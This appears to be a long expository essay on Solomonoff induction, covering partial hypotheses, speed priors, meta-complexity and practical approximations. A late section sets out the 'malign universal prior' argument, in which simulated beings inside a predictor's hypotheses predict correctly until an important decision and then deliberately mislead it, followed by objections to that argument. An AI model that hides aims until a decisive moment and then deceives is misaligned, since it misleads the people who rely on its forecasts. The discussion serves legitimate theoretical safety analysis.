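Suppose a sequence begins 00 11 00 00 11 00 and continues in pairs of equal bits, with the odd bits following no computable rule. "Every even bit repeats the bit before it" is a *partial hypothesis*, because it predicts half of the data and makes no forecast for the rest. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon learn to predict the even bits, so a universal predictor ought to learn them too.

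The theorems so far do not settle whether it does. Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts converge for every computable measure. If a fair coin determines the odd bits, the sequence has a computable source, so $M$'s forecasts converge. But if an opponent chooses the odd bits by an incomputable method, no program prints the sequence, and it may have no computable source.

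The regret bound still applies, but it covers only the total log loss. A complete hypothesis that treats each odd-position bit as a fair coin toss and the next bit as a copy of it loses one bit per pair. Over a million pairs, $M$ therefore loses at most a million bits plus a constant. $M$ could lose a thousand bits on the even positions and still satisfy this bound if it lost a thousand fewer than the hypothesis on the odd ones.

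### What the normalised prior learns

Lattimore and colleagues consider rules that take the past bits and either predict the next bit or abstain. A rule is *total* if it does one or the other in finite time for every possible string. They prove that if a total computable rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence, all of them correct, then the normalised prior's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

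1. Take all strings that end with the rule's first mistake, such as 01, 10, 0001 and 1110 for the repeated bits. None is a prefix of another, because the longer string would then contain an earlier mistake.
2. The values of $M$ on these strings therefore add up to at most 1, and a computer can approximate them from below. As with the strings 0, 10, 110 in the earlier example of a run of 1s, it follows that $M(y)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(y)}$ for each such string $y$.
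3. Changing the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant. If $x$ is the data up to and including a correctly predicted bit, the forecast for the wrong bit was therefore at most

$$c\,\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{M(x)}$$

for some constant $c$.

4. This ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

The numerator reflects programs that print $x$ and halt, while $M(x)$ includes every program whose output begins with $x$. If $x$ is a long run of 1s, for example, the numerator is tiny, but program A keeps $M(x)$ above $2^{-10}$.

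The rule must be total because the second step requires a computer to find the rule's first mistake on the output of every program, including outputs that never occur in the data. If the rule ran forever on some string, the computer might never determine whether the rule made a mistake there.

Lattimore and colleagues relax this requirement slightly, so that the rule only has to give an answer at every point of the actual sequence. Suppose the data list programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule can predict that bit by running the program. The rule would never finish on a program that runs forever without printing anything, but this doesn't matter because the list contains no such program.

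A harder case is the output of the halting device described earlier, which gives a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A rule can run the next program and predict a 1 if it halts. If the program doesn't halt, the rule runs forever instead of abstaining, and no total rule could replace it without solving the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules but leave the question open.

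The last step of the proof depends on an inequality that Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky communicated privately to Hutter in 2010. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (October 2026), Bauwens and Kuznetsov write that they found no public proof of the inequality. Their own bound on the squared errors implies that the forecasts converge for every total rule, so that result no longer depends on the inequality. Their bound does not cover rules that are defined only along the actual sequence.

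### Why the unnormalised prior can fail

Without normalisation, $M$ can keep assigning some probability to the sequence having no further bits. Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which $M$ assigns nearly all of its probability to this outcome.

A program can start with the empty string and search for a next bit that would give the extended string a probability above $2^{-200}$ under $M$. When it finds one, it prints the other bit and repeats. Each step excludes more than $2^{-200}$ of the total probability, so the program prints only finitely many bits and then searches forever. The two possible continuations of the final string have a total probability of at most $2^{-199}$. If the program is 100 bits long, the final string has a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, so the probability under $M$ that another bit follows it is at most $2^{-99}$.

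Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, with ever smaller thresholds, and then double every bit. The silent programs for the original sequence become silent programs for the doubled one. At infinitely many even positions, these programs account for a share of the forecast that does not shrink to zero, so $M$'s probability for the correct bit does not tend to 1.

The correct bit's probability never falls below a fixed positive number, while the wrong bit's probability tends to zero. Someone who always guesses the more probable bit will therefore, from some point on, guess every even-numbered bit correctly.

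The failure may also depend on how one defines $M$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow $M$ to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, a wider class than the priors of universal machines. They think only some members of this class fail on repeated bits.

### How large the errors can be

On a sequence that is computable as a whole, the sum of $M$'s errors is at most proportional to the length of the program. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for selected bits, with the complexity of the rule in place of the complexity of the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that it doesn't, even for the rule that every even bit is 0. The same argument works for repeated bits. For infinitely many lengths $N$, there is a string of that length that obeys the rule and on which the normalised errors at even positions add up to at least a constant times

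$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}.$$

This grows very slowly. Ignoring the constant, it is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for $2^{1000}$ bits. The theorem gives a different string for each length, not one infinite sequence on which the total becomes infinite.

The cause is the ratio in the convergence proof above. Although it tends to zero, Andreev and Kumok (2014) proved in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* that its values add up to infinity on some sequences. Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain their lower bound from that proof.

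Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of the squared errors is always finite, using a game between Alice and Bob. Alice places weights that total at most 1 on strings. Each weight stands for the probability that $M$ gives to a mistake after that string. Bob chooses a semimeasure and tries to keep Alice's weights small compared with his own probabilities along every path. When he adds probability to a string, he also adds it to all the string's prefixes.

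Suppose Bob wants fewer than ten strings on any path to have a weight above a tenth of the probability he gives them. Whenever ten strings on one path exceed this limit, he adds probability to the longest until one of them is back within it. If he adds 0.01, each of the ten excesses falls by 0.001, so the total excess falls by 0.01. Alice's weights can create a total excess of at most 1, so Bob never needs to add more than 1 in total.

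If Bob could do this for every such limit at once, the ratios along a path could still be as large as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is only about 1.64. Bob actually has to accept slightly weaker limits, but these still keep the sum of squares finite.

This method gives a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Bob's semimeasure depends on the rule, so if the rule takes $k$ bits, $M$ may give the semimeasure a weight of only about $2^{-k}$. In the standard proof, the bound depends only on the logarithm of the weight. Here $M$'s error can be about $2^k$ times Bob's ratio, and the squared errors add up to at most a constant times $k^4\,4^k$. For a 100-bit rule, this expression is about $10^{68}$, compared with a bound of 34.7 plus a constant for a complete source of the same length. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether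 a polynomial bound holds.

### Sorting films

One practical use of predicting only selected bits is *online classification*, which means labelling examples one after another. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine training a predictor to distinguish black-and-white films from color films. The data alternate between a film's computer file and its label. The rule for the labels should be fairly simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films might be very complex, and it is not clear what "realistic" would mean.

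Solomonoff's theorem treats films and their labels as the output of a single source. Suppose the rule for labelling the films takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the source of the films takes at least a billion. The bound on the total squared error is then about 347 million, which is too large to guarantee anything useful for ten thousand labelled films.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if a $k$-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a constant times $k^3(\log k)^4$. The constant depends on the time limit, but the bound holds for any films in any order, however complex they are.

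The time limit lets a computer list all the candidate classifiers and cut off any that run too long. The proof adapts the halving algorithm, which Nick Littlestone described in 1988. This algorithm gives each example the label that most of the remaining classifiers choose, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. If one of 1,024 candidates is correct, the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes.

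For $k=100$, the polynomial expression is about 2 billion, which is far less than $10^{68}$. But the halving algorithm would make at most 100 mistakes with $2^{100}$ candidates, although nobody could run it on so many. The theorem therefore shows that complex films cannot prevent $M$ from learning a simple rule, but not that $M$ learns it quickly. The unsquared errors can still add up to any amount, even if the correct label is always 0.

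A predictor that doesn't have to forecast the films has a much better guarantee. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe an *online* version of the universal prior, which takes the films as given and assigns probabilities only to labels. Its errors on the labels add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit rule. The standard proof works here because the films add nothing to the log loss, so good forecasts of films cannot offset bad forecasts of labels. However, someone has to decide in advance which parts of the data are inputs and which are labels, whereas $M$ can detect a regularity without that division.

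### Filling the gaps with the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum obtains an equally strong kind of bound without a fixed division into inputs and labels. The bound applies to the best predictor among programs that share a reflective oracle. That predictor can compute its own forecasts using the oracle.

The proof turns a partial rule into a complete hypothesis, which follows the rule wherever the rule makes a forecast and copies the predictor's forecast everywhere else. The completed hypothesis and the predictor have the same log loss on the copied forecasts, so their totals can differ only on the bits that the rule predicts. A program with the oracle can calculate the completed hypothesis, so the predictor dominates it. If the rule takes $k$ bits, the predictor's log loss on the predicted bits exceeds the rule's by at most $k$ bits plus a constant.

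A rule that is always right has no log loss, so if a 100-bit rule predicts the repeated bits, the predictor's errors on the even positions add up to at most 69.3 plus a constant, however the odd bits are chosen.

The method also covers rules that give only a range of probabilities. Suppose a rule states that after a 1, the probability of another 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the predictor forecasts 0.5, the completed hypothesis uses 0.6 instead. If the predictor forecasts 0.7, the completed hypothesis copies it. Kusum measures the error as the distance from the forecast to the permitted range. For every source that respects the ranges, the expected squared errors add up to at most

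$$\tfrac12\,(k+c)\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is the length of a program for the ranges and $c$ is a constant. For statements about the next $m$ bits, the bound is roughly $m$ times as large.

This proof does not work for the ordinary universal prior, because a hypothesis that copies $M$'s forecasts need not be lower semicomputable. The normalised prior does not dominate all of its own completed hypotheses. If it did, its errors on the repeated bits would have a bounded sum, which contradicts Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result.

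It is still an open question whether the normalised prior learns partial rules that give probabilities. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks about a simple case, in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an adversary who sees only the past bits chooses the even bits by an incomputable method. The question is whether the forecasts for the odd bits converge to 1/2. By Kusum's theorem, they converge with probability 1 for the predictor with a reflective oracle. Kusum notes that the theorem does not answer the general question for the ordinary predictor.

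### Specialist experts

Another approach uses partial rules as the basic hypotheses. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) traces the model of *specialist* or *sleeping* experts to work by Blum and by Freund and colleagues in 1997. Each expert may abstain at any step, and the forecast averages only the experts that make a prediction. Regret relative to an expert counts only the steps at which that expert predicts.

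*MetaCURL* (2024) describes the standard construction, which treats a sleeping expert as if it had made the awake experts' combined forecast. Kusum fills the gaps in a partial rule in much the same way. With a finite list of computable experts, a computer can calculate the combined forecast without an oracle.

Suppose a fair-coin expert with weight 0.9 is always awake, and a specialist with weight 0.1 wakes only at even positions and predicts with certainty that each even bit repeats the bit before it. The mixture gives the first repetition probability $0.9\times 0.5+0.1=0.55$. The odd bits never change the weights, and each repetition doubles the odds in the specialist's favor. After ten repetitions, those odds are about 114 to 1, and the forecast probability of another repetition is 0.996. If every even bit repeats the one before it, the total log loss on the even bits never exceeds $\log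 10$, or 3.3 bits, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits.

This simple mixture therefore has a guarantee that the universal prior lacks, but the guarantee covers only the rules on the mixture's list. No program can list all the total computable rules and nothing else, and a specialist that always makes a prediction is a complete hypothesis, so Putnam's diagonal argument still applies to any computable mixture of specialists.

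The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that sleeping experts can also represent a list of hypotheses that grows over time. An expert added later counts as asleep until it is added, so it gets no credit for earlier data it would have predicted correctly. If general relativity were added only when Einstein proposed it, it would not get the credit that Solomonoff's theory gives it for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

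### Incomplete models

Some partial hypotheses apply at every step but only partly determine the probabilities. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of observations numbered 0 to 3 and the claim that the next one is odd, which leaves open whether it will be 1 or 3. Another example is the claim that each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 0.1. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that reports a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

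Kosoy represents such a claim as an *incomplete model*, a set of probability measures that contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to any model on the list that contains the true source. The source may behave in any way that the model permits, and may even react to the forecasts.

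The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Suppose the forecaster assigns probability 0.8 to the bit repeating. A gambler who trusts the rule pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bit repeats, and gains 0.2. If this happened infinitely often, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit. Kosoy sets the prices so that all the gamblers together make no net profit, which limits what each of them can win. The forecaster can therefore assign a repetition a probability of 0.8 or less only finitely many times.

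Kosoy's theorem covers forecasts further ahead as well as the next observation. However, its convergence is weaker than the merging that Bayesian mixtures achieve, and the theorem gives no convergence rate. Kosoy also does not analyse how much computation the forecaster would need. Kusum's theorem covers a narrower class of models, defined by computable ranges for the next bit, but it gives a convergence rate, and a single predictor works for every model in the class.

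Incomplete models do not compete for probability as complete hypotheses do. "Every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" and "every tenth bit is 0" can both be true of the same source, and Kosoy's forecasts then converge to both models. Since an incomplete model assigns no single probability to the data, Bayes' rule gives no posterior odds between two of them. Specialists do have weights, but a specialist's weight reflects how well it has predicted while awake compared with the other experts, not the probability that its rule is true.

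## What follows from ignoring running time

A program's weight in the universal prior depends on its length, not its running time. A program that takes a trillion years to print the next bit has the same weight as one of the same length that takes a microsecond. In effect, the theory assumes a reasoner who knows at once what every program will print, and therefore knows every consequence of every hypothesis. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

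For people, working out what a theory predicts can be as hard as collecting the data. In the earlier example of Mercury's orbit, nobody knew that general relativity accounted for the anomaly until Einstein did the calculation in 1915. A logically omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing from the calculation, which involved no new observation, but it gave people a good reason to raise the odds of the theory.

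Data can therefore separate two hypotheses in principle even when no one can tell them apart in practice. Encryption software can stretch a short secret key into a long string of bits that looks like coin tosses. Suppose program G does this with 2,000 bits of instructions and a 256-bit key, and the data are its output. The competing hypothesis is program C from the earlier examples, which takes 5 bits and behaves like a fair coin. G starts 2,251 bits behind and gains one bit with each observation, so after 3,000 observations the odds are $2^{749}$ to 1 in its favor. $M$'s total log loss on the string never exceeds 2,256 bits. But someone without the key would have to find it among $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) possibilities. If the encryption is good, no feasible method does much better than guessing, and this person cannot tell G's output from coin tosses.

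### Levin's cost

Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. The cost of printing a string $x$ with program $p$ is

$$\text{cost}(p,x)=\ell(p)+\log t(p,x),$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time adds as much to the cost as one more bit of length.

Suppose two programs both fit the data but predict different next bits. P is 50 bits long and takes $2^{60}$ steps, while Q is 55 bits long and takes $2^{10}$. At a billion steps per second, P would run for about 37 years and Q for about a microsecond. The universal prior gives P 32 times the weight of Q, so if we ignore all other programs, P's bit has a probability of 0.97. Levin's measure adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, which gives 50 + 60 = 110 for P and 55 + 10 = 65 for Q. If a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus this sum, Q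 has $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, times the weight of P.

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to find a program by search. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. P is 50 bits long, so it gets $2^{60}$ steps in phase 110 and finishes then. Q finishes in phase 65. The first 65 phases take about $2^{72}$ steps in total, and the first 110 take about $2^{118}$. A program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time the search takes to reach its output.

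This is a practical reason to prefer Q, but it doesn't show that Q is more likely to be true. *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* suggests a reason to think it might be, which is that decoding a short description should take no longer than the process that generated the data. If a simple device produced the data in a second, a computation that takes 37 years is an implausible account of how it did so. This argument is much weaker for data from a large physical system such as the atmosphere, where a huge number of events may contribute to each observation.

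### Two speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first *speed prior* in 2002. In *The New AI*, he bases it on a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, namely that a computation generates the observations themselves and not only their probabilities. His prior is a weighted sum over the phases of the search. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

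where the sum runs over the programs that print $x$. Length counts twice because a longer program has a lower weight within each phase and also gets fewer steps. Filan and colleagues propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$, that uses Levin's cost directly and so has $2^{-\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-2\ell(p)}$.

| Prior | Weight of P | Weight of Q | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-55}$ | 32 to 1 for P |
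| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-110}$ | $2^{-65}$ | $2^{45}$ to 1 for Q |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-160}$ | $2^{-120}$ | $2^{40}$ to 1 for Q |

Both speed priors assign little total probability to strings that take a long time to compute. For $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$. This follows from Kraft's inequality, because the usual weight of each program that prints such a string is divided by at least $t$.

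Under $S_{Kt}$, the odds between two programs with identical output can also change as the data grow, which never happens under the universal prior. Suppose one program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, and another is 5 bits longer but takes $n$ steps. The odds in favor of the slower program are 32 to $n$. They are even after 32 bits, and after a million bits they are 31,250 to 1 in favor of the faster program. Filan and colleagues prove that in the long run, only the fastest programs for the data contribute to $S_{Kt}$.

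### What a speed prior can predict

A program's weight under $S_{Kt}$ falls as it runs, even if all its predictions are correct. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data and takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. The total log loss of $S_{Kt}$ is then at most $100+2\log n$ bits, which is 140 after a million observations and 160 after a billion. For $M$, the bound stays at 100 bits. Filan and colleagues conclude that the number of wrong guesses $S_{Kt}$ makes grows at most logarithmically with $n$ on any sequence that a program can print in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

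A similar result holds for random sources whose probabilities a computer can calculate in polynomial time to within a constant factor. The bound on the number of extra wrong guesses has the same form as the one for $M$, except that a quantity that grows like $\log n$ replaces the source's fixed complexity.

The proof does not work for Schmidhuber's prior when the source is random, because random choices are part of a program's input and their length is also counted twice. In the earlier simulation of a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads, the inputs 1 and 01 produce heads and the input 00 produces tails. With their lengths doubled, these inputs have weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16. If we ignore running time and all other programs, the forecast for heads is 5/6 instead of 3/4. Filan and colleagues suspect that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ lacks the guarantee for random sources but leave the question open.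 For deterministic sequences, they prove the same logarithmic limit as for $S_{Kt}$.

Penalizing running time, as $S_{Kt}$ does, mainly weakens the guarantee for sequences that are slow to compute. If the fastest 100-bit program for a sequence takes $2^n$ steps to print $n$ bits, the upper bound on the log loss of $S_{Kt}$ is $100+n$ bits. That is no better than the $n$ bits lost by always forecasting 1/2, while $M$ still loses at most 100 bits.

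The choice of reference machine can also matter more when running time counts. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown. If a second machine squares all running times, P's penalty rises from 110 to 170 bits and Q's from 65 to 75, so Q's lead grows from 45 bits to 95. The change would be larger still with a slower pair of programs, so the invariance theorem's fixed limit on such changes no longer holds.

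In return, both speed priors are computable, but the algorithms of Filan and colleagues are slow. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of observations for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponentially for $S_{Kt}$. For 20 observations, ignoring smaller factors, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes about $2^{40}$ steps, or a trillion, and $S_{Kt}$ takes about $2^{2^{20}}$, a number with more than 300,000 digits. If a program can print the sequence in polynomial time, the number of steps falls to polynomial for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and exponential for $S_{Kt}$.

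No algorithm computes either prior in polynomial time on all data. If one did, Putnam's diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, and the predictor's errors on it would exceed the logarithmic limit, because it guesses wrong every time. A polynomial-time predictor must therefore cover fewer sequences. Filan and colleagues describe one that Vovk published in 1989, which requires someone to fix in advance how complex and how slow the sources may be.

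### Efficient prediction and cryptography

A penalty for running time doesn't help anyone find the encryption key in program G. Once G has the key, it runs quickly, so the penalty adds only slightly to its 2,256 bits. The hard part is finding the key, and whether a fast way to do that exists is a question in *meta-complexity*, the study of how hard it is to compute an object's complexity.

Universal extrapolation means continuing the output of any efficient random process with approximately the right probabilities. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) cites a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin that this is infeasible if and only if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern encryption relies on them.

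The 2020 paper also proves that one-way functions exist exactly if *time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute for a noticeable share of strings. This complexity, written $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. One half of the proof uses a function that takes a program, runs it for $t$ steps and returns the program's length and output. Inverting this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string within $t$ steps. Anyone able to do this quickly could try each length from the shortest up, and the first success would give $K^t(x)$. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert.

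*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a 2026 survey, gives a condition under which efficient prediction has a guarantee similar to Solomonoff's. Suppose a fast randomised algorithm can estimate the complexity of any string $x$ of length $n$, giving an answer that is at least $K(x)$ and exceeds $K^t(x)$ by at most a multiple of $\log n$. Then a single predictor works for every source that has a program of at most $s$ bits running for at most $t$ steps. In a long enough sequence, its forecasts are close to the true probabilities for most positions, and its running time is polynomial in $s$, $t$ and the required accuracy.

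The proof replaces the universal prior with a version that stops every program after $t$ steps. An older method can sample continuations from this version, but its running time is exponential in the *computational depth* of the past data, which is roughly the number of bits by which the shortest description shrinks when we remove the time limit. This depth can be as large as $s$, so a 100-bit source could require about $2^{100}$ steps. The new method divides the data into blocks, gives programs all earlier blocks as extra input, and requires them to reproduce only the current one. Under the assumption about estimating complexity, the depths of the blocks add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. Most blocks therefore have a depth of about $\log t$, and a time exponential in $\log t$ is polynomial in $t$.

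The efficient predictor needs much more data than Solomonoff's. For a 100-bit source that produces one bit at a time, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 at 90% of positions takes about 100,000 observations in the classical theory, ignoring constants. The proven figure for the efficient predictor is about 10 trillion. The survey lists closing this gap as an open problem.

The assumption is a more serious obstacle because it implies that there are no one-way functions, even ones that use an additional public string, so secure encryption of the usual kind would be impossible. Most cryptographers expect that one-way functions do exist. If they are right, no efficient predictor can do what $M$ does for all short, fast sources. According to the survey, efficient algorithms are more likely to exist for restricted classes of sources.

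### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Solomonoff's theory deals with uncertainty about which program generates the data, but not about what a given program prints. Suppose Q has correctly predicted ten further bits, and nobody has had time to run P. If P also predicted them all correctly, it still leads by 32 to 1 under the universal prior. If it made a mistake, the data have eliminated it. Someone who provisionally assigns a probability of 1/2 to P having predicted each bit correctly would halve its odds ten times, which puts Q ahead by 32 to 1. If running P later shows that it got all ten right, the odds return to 32 to 1 in its favor.

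Someone who hasn't run a program can reasonably be uncertain about its output, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. The output follows from the code, so a coherent reasoner must already give each possible output a probability of 0 or 1. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which replaces this requirement with a weaker one. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs print, and revises them as it finds proofs.

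A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in a betting market, as in Kosoy's forecaster. The prices must not let any trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if only half of P's bits turn out to be 1s, the price of a 1 cannot stay at 0.7. The inductor can therefore learn reasonable probabilities for bits it hasn't yet had time to compute.

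Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the requirement, so logical inductors are computable, unlike $M$. However, their algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long the prices may remain poor.

### Programs that contain other reasoners

Ignoring running time also allows very short programs to do enormous amounts of computation, such as simulating a universe. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior "malign", because beings inside such simulations could deliberately influence its forecasts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail, with five premises.

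1. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. A further short instruction can read a string of bits from some place in such a universe, and the beings can control what happens there.
3. The beings want to influence other worlds, and can work out which sequences people there will ask the universal prior to predict before an important decision.
4. The beings reproduce such a sequence correctly up to that decision, so the data do not eliminate their program. They then choose a continuation that serves their own aims.
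5. Their program is short enough to have a substantial share of the weight among programs that fit the data.

As evidence for simple universes, Xu cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule. Programs for it can be as short as 6 bytes in some languages. Xu guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output would together take about 16 bytes, plausibly 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate because Xu mentions small patterns that grow or copy themselves, but none known to produce intelligence.

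One objection is that the beings might not control the output, because the simplest instructions read a cell from the first step, long before any beings exist. Xu replies that an ordinary program for the same data also needs a complicated instruction to pick out the observer, and that a late starting time can have a short description. The beings might also be unable to change a cell fast enough. They could calculate the whole message beforehand and send it later, or use a slower place in their universe, though this would require a longer instruction.

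One objection to the premise about motive is that simulating other worlds takes resources the beings could use for their own aims. Xu answers that some universes may have spare computing power. Beings with opposing aims might also cancel out each other's influence, but since weight falls exponentially with program length, a single simple universe could have most of the influence. Xu also suggests choosing the reference machine according to very precise historical details, so that beings could not predict the choice, and so would not know where their influence was greatest, unless they could simulate history accurately enough.

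*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) raises a deeper objection to the claim that the beings can work out which sequences matter. They live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At most, they could simulate people who use a computable approximation, and influencing $M$ need not influence that approximation. If the approximation runs the beings' own program, they must also simulate a world that contains a slower copy of themselves. By the time the simulation showed which of their actions mattered, they would have taken those actions long ago.

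A commenter on the post replies that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert who advises a government can guess how officials choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government. This reply makes rough guesses plausible, but premise 4 requires the beings to reproduce another world's observations exactly and to know which false forecast would benefit them. Neither the argument nor the reply shows that the beings could do both without a complete simulation.

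Program B must specify when to switch from 1s to 0s, but a program that predicts correctly and then deceives needs no extra bits for this because, as Xu points out, the beings inside it decide when to switch. The program still has to describe the beings' universe, which takes 80 to 8,000 bits on Xu's figures. Selecting our laws and observations from all those the beings might imitate takes about as many bits as it does in an ordinary program.

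The beings' program can make up some of this difference because they can ignore sequences that don't interest them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable reference machine, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. These guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits, which still leaves the ordinary program at least 40 bits ahead. Xu also estimates that the observations before an important decision contain about a million bytes. Both programs must account for those bytes, and the odds depend on the difference between the programs' lengths, so 1,000 bytes isn't negligible. The saving could be larger if the sequences that interest the beings are much rarer than these guesses imply, so the estimate neither refutes the argument nor supports premise 5.

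If the true source is deterministic and has a 600-bit program, Solomonoff's theorem limits $M$'s total error to at most 416 plus a constant, whatever the simulated beings do. Each false prediction also eliminates the program that made it. But the errors can still fall on the most important forecasts, and one error may be enough for the beings' purposes.

Another response accepts the conclusion but denies that it is a defect. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes his earlier view that if good reasoning gives a high probability to living in a simulation whose operators will interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too. He has since partly changed his mind. A commenter on the post sees this as more a problem of decision theory, since the operators gain nothing by interfering with people who refuse to act on such forecasts.

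A penalty for running time makes the beings' program less likely, because life has to evolve and investigate other worlds before the output is useful. If this takes $2^{300}$ steps and a model of the observer's immediate surroundings takes $2^{40}$, the penalty for the beings' program is 260 bits larger. A program that simulates our own universe from its beginning would incur a similar penalty. The penalty therefore favors local models over any simulation of a universe, whether or not anyone in it interferes.

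Xu allows that a universe with very fast beings might still dominate a speed prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives another reason for doubt. A program might be both short and fast if it reasoned abstractly about how likely it is that aliens control the observations, perhaps with something like a logical inductor, instead of simulating the aliens step by step. A commenter asks how the program could know what the aliens would print without simulating them. Unless it can find this out with less computation, the time penalty still applies to most of the computation.

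## How practical methods compare

No computer can calculate the universal prior's forecasts, so practical methods restrict the list of hypotheses, discard most of the hypotheses on it, or do both. The table shows what each method does and which guarantee remains, and includes the universal prior for comparison.

| Method | Hypotheses | Treatment of rivals | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
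| Universal prior | All lower semicomputable semimeasures | Averages them | Fixed limit on regret against each hypothesis, on any data |
| Speed priors | All programs, with a penalty for running time | Average them | Small total error on sequences that a program can print quickly |
| Minimum description length and minimum message length (two-part codes) | A countable list, or a family with rounded parameters | Keep the best | Convergence if the source is on the list, possibly after far more errors |
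| Context tree weighting | Rules based on the last few bits | Averages them exactly | Regret against each rule grows only logarithmically, on any data |
| Neural network trained on one data set | Whatever its parameters can express | Usually keeps one | No comparable general guarantee |
| Neural network trained on outputs of random programs | Programs within a time limit | Imitates an average | Matches the average only if training is perfect |
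| Ranking by a language model | A few proposed descriptions | Averages them | None if the right description is missing |

### Two-part codes

Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced *minimum message length* in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen introduced *minimum description length* in 1978. In their basic form, both methods describe the data in two parts. The first part specifies a hypothesis $\nu$, and the second encodes the data $x$ using that hypothesis's probabilities. The method keeps the hypothesis with the smallest total length,

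$$-\log w(\nu)-\log \nu(x),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight. This is also the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same two numbers.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 70 times in 100 tosses, in no particular order. The lengths of the four hypotheses below are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
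| Heads has probability 0.5 | 5 | 100.0 | 105.0 |
| Heads has probability 0.75 | 10 | 89.1 | 99.1 |
| Heads has probability 0.70 | 15 | 88.1 | 103.1 |
| A program stores all 100 results | 120 | 0 | 120.0 |

The best choice is 0.75. Although 0.70 fits slightly better, it takes five more bits to specify and shortens the encoding of the data by only one bit. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would shorten the encoding by nine bits and become the best choice. After the first hundred tosses, the chosen hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.75, and a mixture of all four hypotheses gives 0.743. Discarding the other three makes little difference here because the best hypothesis has 93% of the weight.

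A coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, and most real numbers have no finite description. Legg and colleagues note that both methods therefore need a suitable way to round continuous parameters. After $n$ tosses, the observed frequency typically differs from the bias by roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so finer digits are not worth their length. A parameter then takes about $\tfrac12\log n$ bits, or about 10 bits for a million tosses.

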